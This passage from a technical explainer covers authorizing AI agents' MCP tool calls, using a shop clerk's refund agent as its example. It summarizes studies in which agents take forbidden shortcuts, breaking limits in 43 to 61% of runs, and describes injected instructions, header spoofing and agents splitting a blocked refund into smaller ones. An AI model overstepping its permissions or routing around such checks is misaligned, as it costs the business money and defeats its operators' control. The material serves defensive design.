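In the ordinary MCP flow, Maya approves the agent's access to each server herself. A shop with 200 clerks and 20 servers would need 4,000 approvals and would have no central control over them. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that has been stable since June 2026, moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the system that signs employees in and stores their groups and roles.

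Suppose Maya's agent needs the parcel-tracking server that another company runs. The client gets access in four steps:

1. Maya signs in to the host with her work account. The identity provider gives the client an ID token, which is a signed statement of who she is.
2. The client sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for access to the parcel server. The identity provider checks the shop's policy, for example whether Maya's group may use that server. If the policy allows it, the identity provider issues a signed assertion called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG).
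3. The client presents the ID-JAG to the parcel company's authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token.
4. The client calls the parcel server with the access token, as in the ordinary flow.

Decoded, the main fields of Maya's ID-JAG might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://id.shop.example",
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "https://login.parcels.example",
  "client_id": "support-app",
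  "resource": "https://mcp.parcels.example",
  "scope": "parcels:read",
  "iat": 1796468400,
  "exp": 1796468700
}
```

The audience is the parcel company's authorization server, so the client can't use the ID-JAG directly at the MCP server. `client_id` identifies the program that may exchange the ID-JAG. That program must authenticate with its own credentials, so a thief who has only the ID-JAG can't exchange it.

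Maya sees no consent screen for the parcel server because its authorization server accepts the signed grant in place of her approval. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the IETF draft that defines the ID-JAG, still lets that authorization server reduce or refuse the requested access under its own policy. The draft recommends the method only for programs that can keep a credential secret. Other programs should send the user through the ordinary consent flow.

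Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, according to the Model Context Protocol's announcement. Anthropic added it to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code supports it too. The first servers to support it came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. The ID-JAG is still changing, though. The May draft was version 04, and Attesto Phoenix's documentation for one implementation, *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)*, already follows version 06.

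The main benefit for a company is that administrators can set access by group and role in one place and keep one record of those decisions. A new clerk gets access to the right servers at the first sign-in, and when a clerk leaves, nobody has to cancel access server by server. The extension also helps keep work and personal accounts separate. In the ordinary flow, Maya might connect her private Figma account to the agent by mistake and put the shop's designs there. In the new flow, she doesn't choose an account, because the ID-JAG identifies her by her work account.

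But the identity provider decides only which servers Maya's agent may reach, and with which scopes. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the identity provider applies the company's policy before issuing the ID-JAG, and the agent's later calls go straight to the MCP server. If the shop used this extension for refunds, the identity provider could grant `refunds:create`, but the server would still have to refuse a $400 refund or a second $40 refund on the coat.

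Besides scopes, an ID-JAG can carry the structured authorization details defined in RFC 9396, in an optional field. It could therefore include the $100 limit, but the MCP server would still have to check it. Attesto Phoenix accepts no such details by default and advises operators to enable only the types that the server can enforce.

The missing consent screen is also a drawback, because in the ordinary flow the screen could alert Maya to an injected refund. With the extension, the client can request an ID-JAG with the additional scope, and if the policy lets clerks make refunds, it gets one without Maya noticing. The identity provider may require Maya to sign in again, but only if the company's policy calls for it. Losing the screen may matter little in practice, since people who see many consent screens probably stop reading them.

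### How quickly revocation takes effect

Suppose Maya leaves the shop at noon and an administrator disables her account. The identity provider can refuse new ID-JAGs at once, but an access token that the client already holds may keep working until it expires. The Model Context Protocol documentation's statement that revoking access at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients is therefore true of new ID-JAGs, but not necessarily of existing access tokens.

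Let g be the lifetime of an ID-JAG and t the lifetime of an access token. A client could get an ID-JAG just before noon, exchange it just before it expires, and then use the access token for its full lifetime. Without another way to cancel tokens, access can therefore outlast revocation by up to

g + t

In Parecki and colleagues' example, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. Maya's agent could then keep working until 12:05 the next day. With a ten-minute access token, it would have to stop by 12:15. These lifetimes only illustrate the format, but a short-lived ID-JAG isn't enough to end access quickly if the access token lasts much longer. Attesto Phoenix advises operators to base the access token's lifetime on how long a removed member may keep access.

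This limit also holds only if the client must return to the identity provider. Parecki and colleagues advise authorization servers not to issue a refresh token in exchange for an ID-JAG, since the client could use it to renew its access without another check of the company's policy. Short token lifetimes increase traffic. A client that runs around the clock needs 144 ten-minute tokens a day for each server, instead of one 24-hour token.

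A company can shorten the delay further with the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets the identity provider notify other systems when it ends a session or disables an account. Under the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, systems may choose whether to subscribe to these notices, but a subscriber must stop accepting the affected tokens without undue delay. But revocation can't remove data from the conversation once the agent has read it.

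### When a request passes through several systems

Maya's request may also pass through systems she never deals with. Suppose the support agent hands the complaint to a returns agent, which calls the shop's MCP server, which calls the payment provider. If each system uses only its own account for the next call, the payment provider receives a request from `shop-server` to send $40. It can't apply a rule about Maya or either agent, or act on the fact that Maya has left. Its log doesn't show who started the request, so an investigator has to piece that together from several systems' records. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes this problem in existing audit methods, which often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated to whom.

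Authority can also grow along the way. The returns agent may have rights that the support agent lacks, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that agents can together do something that neither could do alone. It recommends narrowing the scope at each step and forbids expanding it beyond what the delegating principal may do. With A₁ for the support agent's rights and A₂ for the returns agent's, the intersection rule becomes

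U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ T

The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends a limit on the number of steps. When someone revokes a delegation, everything delegated from it should end too.

To apply this rule, the last server has to know about Maya and both agents. Within one company, a transaction token can carry some of this information. The first service exchanges the access token for a short-lived token that identifies the user and describes one transaction, such as a $40 refund on order 1042. Kasselman and colleagues explain that nobody can use that token for another transaction or a different amount. Someone who steals the token from a log therefore can't use it to issue a $4,000 refund.

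When a call crosses from one company to another, the calling system can get a grant in its own domain and exchange it for an access token in the next. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) repeats this protocol at every boundary. The ID-JAG is a specific version of this method that covers only one boundary. Parecki and colleagues forbid reusing an ID-JAG at another authorization server further along, so the next system needs a new one.

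Getting a new ID-JAG can be difficult if Maya hands over the complaint and goes home. The identity provider issues an ID-JAG in exchange for evidence of her sign-in, which the client has but the parcel company's server doesn't. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that lets the identity provider issue the next ID-JAG after the user has left.

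The standards also lack a consistent way to name the agent. Kasselman and colleagues identify it in the token's `client_id` field, while the Coalition for Secure AI uses `act`. One client may run several agents, so `client_id` may not tell them apart. The ID-JAG draft has an optional `act` field but doesn't define how an identity provider should verify the agent. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client might combine Maya's valid ID token with an unrelated agent's token and so overstate what that agent may do. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to represent the agent across different kinds of token. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed that the consent request also identify the agent, so that Maya would approve a specific agent, but the draft has expired.

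Even a token that names the current agent may not show how the request reached it. The existing standard for exchanging tokens doesn't define a verifiable history of a request that passes through several steps. IETF's *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), another draft, would add one to the token. The OpenID Foundation's white paper also covers agents that create or instruct other agents. It found that current models can't track an agent that alternates between acting for a user and acting on its own, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*. If the support agent looks for late parcels at night and helps Maya by day, a server has to determine which of the two the agent is doing before it can apply the right rules.

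Most of this work is at an early stage. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them, and many never become standards. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has got further than most, since an IETF working group adopted it and by September had replaced it with its own draft. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms assume a single trust domain and only a few delegation steps, and can't adequately express or verify authority that agents pass to one another. The shop can pass Maya's identity through its own servers, but it can't make the payment provider accept or check it.

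## Rules on tools, arguments and conditions

When the shop receives a $400 refund request, the access token can show that it comes from Maya through `support-agent` and that her scopes include refunds. To decide whether $400 is too much, the shop also needs a rule that considers the amount, the order and the date. Such rules are the most fine-grained control a company can apply at the tool interface.

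### How rules add up to a decision

Cedar is an open-source language for writing these rules. It comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and has two kinds of rule. A `permit` rule matches requests that may go ahead, and a `forbid` rule matches requests that may not. Let P be the set of requests that at least one `permit` rule matches, and F the set that at least one `forbid` rule matches. The decision on a request q is then

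decision(q) = allow if q ∈ P and q ∉ F, and refuse otherwise

If nobody has written any rules, P is empty and the check refuses everything, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* points out. This default protects the shop when it overlooks something. Suppose an update adds a tool called `delete_customer` to the shop's server. If the shop has permitted its three existing tools by name, no agent can call the new one until somebody writes a rule permitting it.

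A prohibition also overrides a permission, so adding a `permit` rule can only let more requests through, and adding a `forbid` rule can only let fewer through. The shop's security team can forbid refunds on old orders without reading other teams' rules, and no later `permit` rule will undo that. The order of the rules doesn't matter, unlike in many firewalls, where the first matching rule decides the outcome.

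### From a whole server to a running total

Rules for `issue_refund` can be coarse or fine:

| The rule depends on | Example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The server | Clerks' agents may use the shop's server | Any call to any of its tools, including `run_sql` |
| The tool | They may call `issue_refund` | A $4,000 refund |
| An argument | The amount is at most $100 | A $100 refund on any order from any region |
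| Conditions | The order is from the clerk's region and belongs to the complaint the clerk has open, the customer paid in the last 30 days, and it is working hours | A second and a third refund on the same order |
| A running total | All refunds on the order together are at most $100 and at most the price paid | One undeserved refund within the limit |

Finer rules need more information. A rule on the server or tool needs only a name from the request, while a rule on the amount needs the arguments. Conditions also need a clock and the shop's records, and a running total needs a history of earlier calls.

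### The refund rule in Cedar

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, checks tool calls against Cedar rules in a gateway between MCP clients and servers. The feature has been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

AgentCore turns each tool call into a Cedar request. The principal is the user the access token identifies, and the token's other claims, such as a role, become tags on the principal. The action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway rather than the order. Order 1042 appears only in the arguments, under `context.input`, and the arguments don't include its region or payment date.

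Something outside the model has to supply those two facts. AgentCore can run a company's own code before each tool call, a feature that HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes. Suppose the shop's code looks up the order and writes its region and the days since payment into two more input fields. The shop has to declare these fields in the tool's input schema, because under AWS's *Schema constraints* every policy must fit a schema that AgentCore generates from the tool list. The shop also changes `amount` from a `number` to an `integer`, in whole dollars. With the gateway's long identifier shortened, the rules might be:

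```cedar
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support-clerk" &&
  principal.hasTag("region") &&
  principal.getTag("region") == context.input.order_region &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 100
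};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.days_since_payment > 30 };
```

Maya's token contains the role `support-clerk` and the region `north`. Three of her agent's requests come out as follows:

| Request | `permit` rule | `forbid` rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 on order 1042, from the north, paid 7 days ago | matches | doesn't match | allow |
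| $400 on order 1042 | doesn't match, because 400 > 100 | doesn't match | refuse |
| $40 on order 1017, from the north, paid 45 days ago | matches | matches, because 45 > 30 | refuse |

The $400 refund fails by default, since neither rule matches it. If the shop later adds a `permit` rule for supervisors, a supervisor's agent can make that refund. The agent still can't refund order 1017, because the prohibition applies to everyone.

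The condition `amount > 0` is easy to forget. The type `integer` includes negative numbers, so a rule that only requires a refund to be less than 100 would allow −400. Depending on its code, the server might process a negative refund by charging the customer.

The source of each fact also matters. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes token claims, which the model can't alter, from tool inputs, which the model writes. The check can safely use the model's `amount`, because the server pays out that same amount. But if the model could fill in `order_region`, it could write `north` for an order from the south, and the southern customer would still get the money. The shop's code must therefore overwrite the two added fields on every call.

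A rule for working hours needs no lookup, but AWS notes that AgentCore accepts times only in UTC. For a shop in New York, nine to five is 14:00 to 22:00 UTC in winter and 13:00 to 21:00 in summer, so somebody has to change the rule twice a year.

### Splitting a large refund

Suppose a customer in Maya's region paid $400 for a table last week and wants a refund. The agent requests $400, and the check blocks it. The agent then makes four refunds of $100, and the check allows each one. This can happen without an attack, because a model may try smaller amounts after a refusal to complete its task. With a limit of L per call, n calls can pay out n × L, and the two rules above don't limit n.

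The shop's original list of what it wants to allow has the same gap. It keeps all refunds on an order within the price paid, which stops a second $40 refund on the $60 coat but not four refunds of $100 on a $400 table. If the shop wants a supervisor to decide on large refunds, it has to limit what a clerk can refund on one order in total. Let s be the sum of the refunds on that order so far, and B the smaller of $100 and the price paid. The check allows a further refund of a only if

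s + a ≤ B

and then adds a to s. Since s starts at zero and no permitted refund takes it past B, the total stays within B however the agent divides it. For the table, the first $100 succeeds and the second fails. The agent could still refund $100 on each of ten tables, so the shop may want another running total for each clerk and day.

Plain Cedar evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones. The surrounding software can keep a running total of refunds and pass it to Cedar with each request. The shop's rule could then include the condition `context.refunded_so_far + context.input.amount <= 100`. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* uses the same approach with a count of calls.

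AWS offers another solution in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that it released as open source in summer 2026. A Dogwood rule can refer to earlier events in a session, which is a series of calls that the calling program groups under one ID. Adapted from an example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a limit of $100 per order looks like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
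  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  exists (refunded: Long).
    (sum a for (a: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund"::request{
           eventResource: resource,
           input.order: context.input.order,
           input.amount: a } && tp(t)))) == refunded
    && refunded > 100
};
```

The rule refuses a refund request if requests for the same order over the last 24 hours, including the current one, total more than $100.

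The word `request` in the middle is important because agents often make calls in parallel. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an example with three transfers of $2,000 and a cap of $5,000. All three requests may arrive before any transfer has gone through. If the rule sums completed transfers, which Dogwood calls `response` events, the total is still zero and all $6,000 is allowed. A rule that sums requests refuses the third transfer. However, it also counts refunds that the payment provider rejects, so it may refuse Maya's second attempt. AgentCore also handles only one authorization request at a time within a session, according to HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), so two parallel checks can't both use the same outdated sum.

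The session is the weak point of this design. The calling program chooses the session ID, and AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new ID starts a new count. The program can't avoid the count by omitting the ID, because a gateway with such rules rejects calls without one. AgentCore also combines the ID with the user's identity, so if Maya and a colleague each refund $100 on the same table, both refunds pass. A rule can cover at most the previous 24 hours, so Monday's refund doesn't count on Wednesday. When an administrator changes one of these rules, AgentCore ends the open sessions and the sums return to zero.

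The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't provide a session to count in either, because version 2026-07-28 removed sessions. For servers that need to carry information from one call to the next, it recommends giving the model a reference to pass back as an argument. That works for continuing a search, but a refund limit shouldn't depend on a reference that the model can change.

The shop is better off keeping the sum in its own refund database, which contains every refund on an order no matter who made it or when. The refund server can read the sum, compare it with the limit and record the new refund in one indivisible step.

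Dogwood is more useful for rules about the order of events within a task. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup in the session returned. A similar refund rule would stop the agent from using an order number the model made up. It wouldn't ensure that the order belongs to the complaint Maya has open, because injected text could make the agent look up another order first.

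### Filtering the list and checking the call

A gateway can apply the policy twice. When the client requests the list of tools, the gateway removes any tool that the policy forbids regardless of arguments. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway checks the call and its arguments against the policy.

AgentCore filters the tool list by evaluating the rules for a specific user without specifying the arguments. It removes a tool if the rules would deny every possible call that user could make to it. Maya's agent would see `issue_refund`, because the policy allows some refunds, but not `delete_customer`.

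The filter alone can't distinguish a $40 refund from a $400 one or stop a client from calling a tool that isn't on the list. A model can pick up a tool's name from a document or injected text, and could easily guess `run_sql`, although AWS argues that a model can't try to use a tool it doesn't know exists. The list may also be out of date. Since July, servers tell clients how long they may keep a copy, so if the shop withdraws a tool at noon, Maya's host may continue to offer it for a while, but the check on each call applies the new policy at once.

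A gateway that only checked calls would enforce the same limits, but the agent would waste time on plans that end in a refusal. The descriptions of forbidden tools would also stay in the model's input, where they can do harm even if nobody calls the tools, as the malicious WhatsApp demonstration that the NSA described showed.

AWS prefers a gateway to checks inside each tool because a company can audit one set of rules more easily than code scattered over many servers. This is a good reason to put the limits on roles, regions and amounts in the gateway. The refund server should check the running total, because it has the records. The agent's program can bypass the gateway if it has a valid token and can reach the shop's server directly, so the server should accept calls only from the gateway.

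### What the headers reveal

Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), clients must now copy part of each call into the HTTP headers, the lines that come before the message body:

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
```

A gateway can tell from these lines that the message is a tool call and which tool it names, so it can refuse any clerk's call to `run_sql` without reading the body. It normally has to read the body to tell whether a refund is for $40 or $400, because the arguments are there.

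A server can also mark simple arguments that the client must copy into headers such as `Mcp-Param-Order`. These can be text, integers or true-or-false values, but not values of type `number`, so the shop's original `amount` field would not qualify. In the specification's `execute_sql` example, the client copies the region of the database into a header and leaves the query in the body.

Copying creates a risk that the gateway and the server will read different values. A malicious client could put `search_orders` in the header and a refund in the body. The server must compare the two and reject the request if they differ. Older versions of the protocol don't require this comparison, so a gateway that relies on the headers should also reject requests that use those versions.

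The Agentic AI Foundation promotes the headers as a way to apply policy without inspecting the body. But the Model Context Protocol forbids gateways and servers from treating the arguments copied into them as trusted input for security decisions, because the model may have influenced those arguments. If a header names a region, for example, the server still has to verify that the user may access it. The proposal that introduced the headers also advises against copying sensitive values, because every system along the way can read and log them.

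### Keeping the rules correct

All of these checks depend on people to write the rules and keep them up to date. Some mistakes can be found by examining the rules alone. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so AWS can translate a policy into logical formulas and search for errors by proof. In one AWS example, a `permit` rule allows gold customers refunds under $100, but a `forbid` rule blocks gold and platinum customers from refunds under $500, so gold customers can't get any refunds.

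In another example, a rule gives a discount on orders of 50 items or more, except for limited editions. Someone narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter. AWS's analysis tool compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive.

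InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because its rules about earlier events don't support this analysis. This is a reason to keep the sum elsewhere and give it to plain Cedar as a fact.

The analysis also can't determine whether $100 is the limit the shop intended, or whether a field still means what it used to. Suppose the shop had stored amounts in cents and set the limit at 10,000. If a server update switches to whole dollars, the rule still fits the schema but now permits refunds of up to $10,000. AgentCore can have a language model translate English instructions into Cedar and then run the analysis on the result. AWS says this makes the rules significantly more accurate but gives no figures, so someone should still read the rules.

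Some of this work is repetitive because the same data is often available through several tools. The shop has to limit Maya to her region separately for `search_orders`, `issue_refund` and `run_sql`. AC4A, a research prototype from the University of Washington (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), attaches permissions to the data instead of to each tool. It arranges each application's data as a tree. A calendar divides into years, months and days, so permission to read 2026 covers every month in it.

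When the agent makes a call, a function written by the application's developer uses the tool's name and arguments to determine which permissions the call needs. The check subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. For example, if an agent wants to read all events in June and July but has permission only for June, July remains. The check refuses the call, and the user can see that permission for July is missing.

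Sharma and Grossman tried this on a flight-booking task with a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June, the agent couldn't read July or add an event on June 29. The same permissions worked when the agent used the websites through a browser, where AC4A covered up the parts of the page the agent wasn't allowed to use. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves, so the trial shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how well agents do ordinary work under it.

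AC4A handles the shop's $100 limit poorly. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that a $200 limit on purchases would require "checkout under $200" as a separate kind of resource, and they plan to add conditions on values. The developer's function also has to be correct. If it reports that a call reads January when the call reads until the middle of February, an agent with permission for January gets the extra two weeks. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these functions the most significant practical limitation of their system.

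### Queries as arguments

Free-form arguments are the hardest to cover with rules. If the shop forbade any call to `run_sql` whose text contains `card_number`, the rule would still allow `SELECT * FROM customers`, which returns every column of the customer table without naming any. An agent may well write that query without trying to get around the rule. With AC4A, the developer's function would have to work out which rows and columns each query reads, and so reproduce much of what the database does.

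Splitting the tool is easier. Google's MCP server for BigQuery, its service for analyzing large data sets, offers both `execute_sql` and `execute_sql_readonly`. The read-only tool rejects custom Python functions and statements that change data or tables, according to *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026). In October 2026, Google's documentation listed six tools on this server, all read-only except `execute_sql`. A rule on the tool's name is therefore enough to separate reading from deleting, and a gateway can apply it using the `Mcp-Name` header.

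Stevens advises companies to also block `execute_sql` through Google Cloud's own permissions. A check inside the agent's program limits what a misled model can do, but other code in that program may still be able to use the agent's credentials. A read-only tool can also read any data its credentials allow. Maya's agent couldn't use such a tool to delete an order, but it could still read card numbers and customer records from every region unless the database itself blocked access.

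## Instructions, tool labels and user approval compared with permissions

Permission rules take work to write and maintain, but they determine what happens to a request after the model has made it. The shop could instead tell the agent in plain English never to refund more than $100, rely on the labels that servers attach to their tools, or have Maya click "Allow" before every call. Each of these can reduce the harm an agent does, but an instruction, a label or a click determines what happens to a request only if a check outside the model acts on it.

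### Limits written into the instructions

The model receives an instruction in the same text as the complaint and everything else the agent has read. The instruction makes a forbidden call less likely, but it's hard to know in advance by how much. If p is the probability of a forbidden call in one task, and the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one forbidden call in n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

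At p = 4%, that comes to 98% over a hundred tasks. A permission check refuses the forbidden call each time, whatever p is.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measures how often models choose forbidden tools. The experiment used 507 tools modeled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub, each tagged with a field such as payments or analytics. Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent from one field to use a tool from another. Fifty name the forbidden operation, 50 only imply it, 50 include a claim of rank that supposedly overrides the rules, and 50 start with a harmless request that leads to a forbidden one.

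Each model faced every task under three conditions. In the first, it saw between 71 and 182 tools from both fields, with no guidance. In the second, it saw the same tools, and its instructions listed the allowed ones by name and forbade the rest. In the third, a gateway removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Allowed tools listed in the instructions | Forbidden tools removed by a gateway |
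|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The list of allowed tools helped Llama a great deal and Qwen very little. Haiku was most vulnerable to requests that claimed authority. Without guidance, it chose a forbidden tool in 96% of these tasks, including one in which a supposed CFO demanded an urgent $5,000 refund from an analytics agent. With the list, it still did so in 22% of them.

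Only the middle column measures how well an instruction works. The rates in the first column don't show disobedience, because nobody had told the models which tools were off limits. The paper's abstract wrongly describes these rates as those of models with explicit instructions. The zeros result from the gateway's design. It hides the forbidden tools and checks the tool's name again when a call arrives, so a program that picked tools at random would also score zero.

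That column probably makes instructions look worse than they are, because Uppala's main test forced the models to call a tool on every task. An analytics agent asked for a refund couldn't decline, and could obey its instructions only by calling an unrelated analytics tool.

In a second test, Uppala let the models choose not to call a tool and gave them 100 requests that the allowed tools couldn't fulfill. With only the list in its instructions, Haiku made no call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. So Haiku nearly always avoided calling a tool when it had that option, although these requests may have been less deceptive than the original 200. With the gateway, the figures were 99%, 86% and 29%. Llama still called a tool in 71% of cases, even though none of the tools shown to it would help.

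The second test also included 140 ordinary requests that the agent was allowed to carry out. The gateway refused none of the permitted calls, but changing the list of tools affected the models' choices. Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the written list to 82.1% with the changed tool list, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku succeeded in about 19% of cases either way.

All three models were small, and two dated from 2024. Newer models resist injected instructions much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With permission prompts switched off and no additional safeguards, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access was 19.03%. By the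 formula above, an attacker who could make a thousand independent attempts at the 0.09% rate would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

Capable models also break limits when there is no attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that broke a limit. For example, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models completed more than 90% of the tasks, but broke a limit in 43 to 61% of runs. For 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without breaking a limit, so the violations were usually unnecessary.

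These rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. An automatic filter accepted a task only if two trial models had taken a shortcut in at least two of eight runs, and one of those models later had the highest rate in the study. The limits also included unwritten professional norms. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) is closer to the shop's case because it tested written policies under an attack that created a conflict of authority. It found that agents broke an explicit policy on data use in 40 of 90 sessions.

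The shop should still tell the agent about the $100 limit, so that it doesn't waste time on refunds the check will block. Instructions can also cover what is hard to put into a rule, such as being generous when a parcel arrived late. But if breaking a limit would cost the shop money or expose a customer's data, the shop needs a check as well.

### Labels that describe a tool

A server can attach labels to the tools it offers, which MCP calls annotations. Besides a display title, there are four of them, and each is true or false. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines them as follows:

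| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value to assume if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, rather than only add to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | true |

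By default, a client should assume that a tool without labels can destroy data, is unsafe to call twice, and reaches the outside world.

The shop's `search_orders` tool is read-only, and `issue_refund` isn't idempotent, because a second $40 refund pays the customer again. The other labels fit less well. A refund adds a record and deletes nothing, so an honest developer could mark it as not destructive even though the money is gone. `run_sql` needs the destructive label because some queries delete data, so Maya's client can't tell from the label that a query only reads one order. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up an advisory group in April 2026 to study such problems, lists labels that change from call to call as an open question.

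Tool annotations have names ending in "hint" because the client can't verify the annotations. When the project was considering them, protocol co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the project requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

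In March 2026, maintainers of the Model Context Protocol distinguished between hints, which can usefully inform a decision even if some servers get them wrong, and contracts, which have to hold. They argue that if a proposed label is valuable only when it's true, the guarantee belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime, where software can enforce it. For example, if the shop needs to be sure that a tool can't send data out, it should block the tool's network access.

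The most common use of annotations is to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A client might run read-only tools without asking but prompt the user before running a destructive one. A gateway can also use annotations in its policy, for example to require approval for every destructive tool. This works well if the company runs its own MCP servers, because its developers can then correct wrong labels. It also saves someone from sorting hundreds of tools by hand.

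Tool labels can be wrong, since a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. If the client skips the approval prompt for read-only tools, the false label removes the only safeguard. Many servers provide no labels, and some clients don't strictly follow the cautious defaults for unlabeled tools. A label also describes only one tool, while the danger may come from using several together.

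A company can avoid the worst effects of false labels by letting labels from outside servers add restrictions but never remove them. For example, a gateway could require approval for any tool labeled destructive, and ignore a read-only label unless the company trusts the server. An untrusted server then can't loosen restrictions by labeling its tool read-only, even when the label is accurate.

The company can also label the tools itself, using a language model. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built an MCP proxy that does this from each tool's name, description and input schema. On 100 unseen tools, the model's label for the main action matched the human annotators' label 90% of the time. In a simulation, rules that used these labels to forbid a whole category of action, such as deleting, failed to block 14% of the tools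 in that category. Yan concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. It also relies on descriptions that the server supplies, and Yan didn't test it on misleading ones.

### Asking the user in the middle of a call

The host can ask Maya to confirm a call before sending it. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that clients show the arguments first.

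The server can ask too, in the middle of a call, if the client supports it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server answers the refund request with a question in place of a result:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_refund": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Refund $40 on order 1042 (coat, $60, paid November 28)? Refunds so far: $0.",
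        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirm"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "state-signed-by-the-server"
}
```

The host shows Maya the question. She can accept it, decline it or close the window, which counts as canceling. If she accepts, the client sends the whole call again with her answer attached:

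```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order": "1042", "amount": 40 },
  "inputResponses": {
    "confirm_refund": {
      "action": "accept",
      "content": { "confirm": true }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "state-signed-by-the-server"
}
```

The server doesn't have to remember the first request, because `requestState` can carry the information the server needs. But the client could alter this field, so a server that bases authorization on it must protect it, for example with a cryptographic signature. The protocol also recommends that the field include the principal, a short expiry time and a digest of the important arguments. If Maya confirms $40 on order 1042 and the second request is for $400, the digests differ and the server rejects the second request.

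The signature doesn't stop someone from sending the same approved request twice before it expires, so the shop's server has to record that it has already used the approval. The signature also doesn't prove that Maya saw a prompt. The client writes the `accept` in the second request, and a faulty or malicious client could write it without showing her one.

The server can get better evidence by sending Maya to its own page. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) calls this URL mode and recommends it for sensitive steps such as payments. The client asks Maya whether to open the address, and she then answers on the shop's page, so her answer doesn't pass through the client. The server must tie the question to her identity so that nobody else can answer it. URL mode doesn't replace the access token, because the protocol forbids servers from using it to authorize users' access to those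 servers.

### What the prompt has to show

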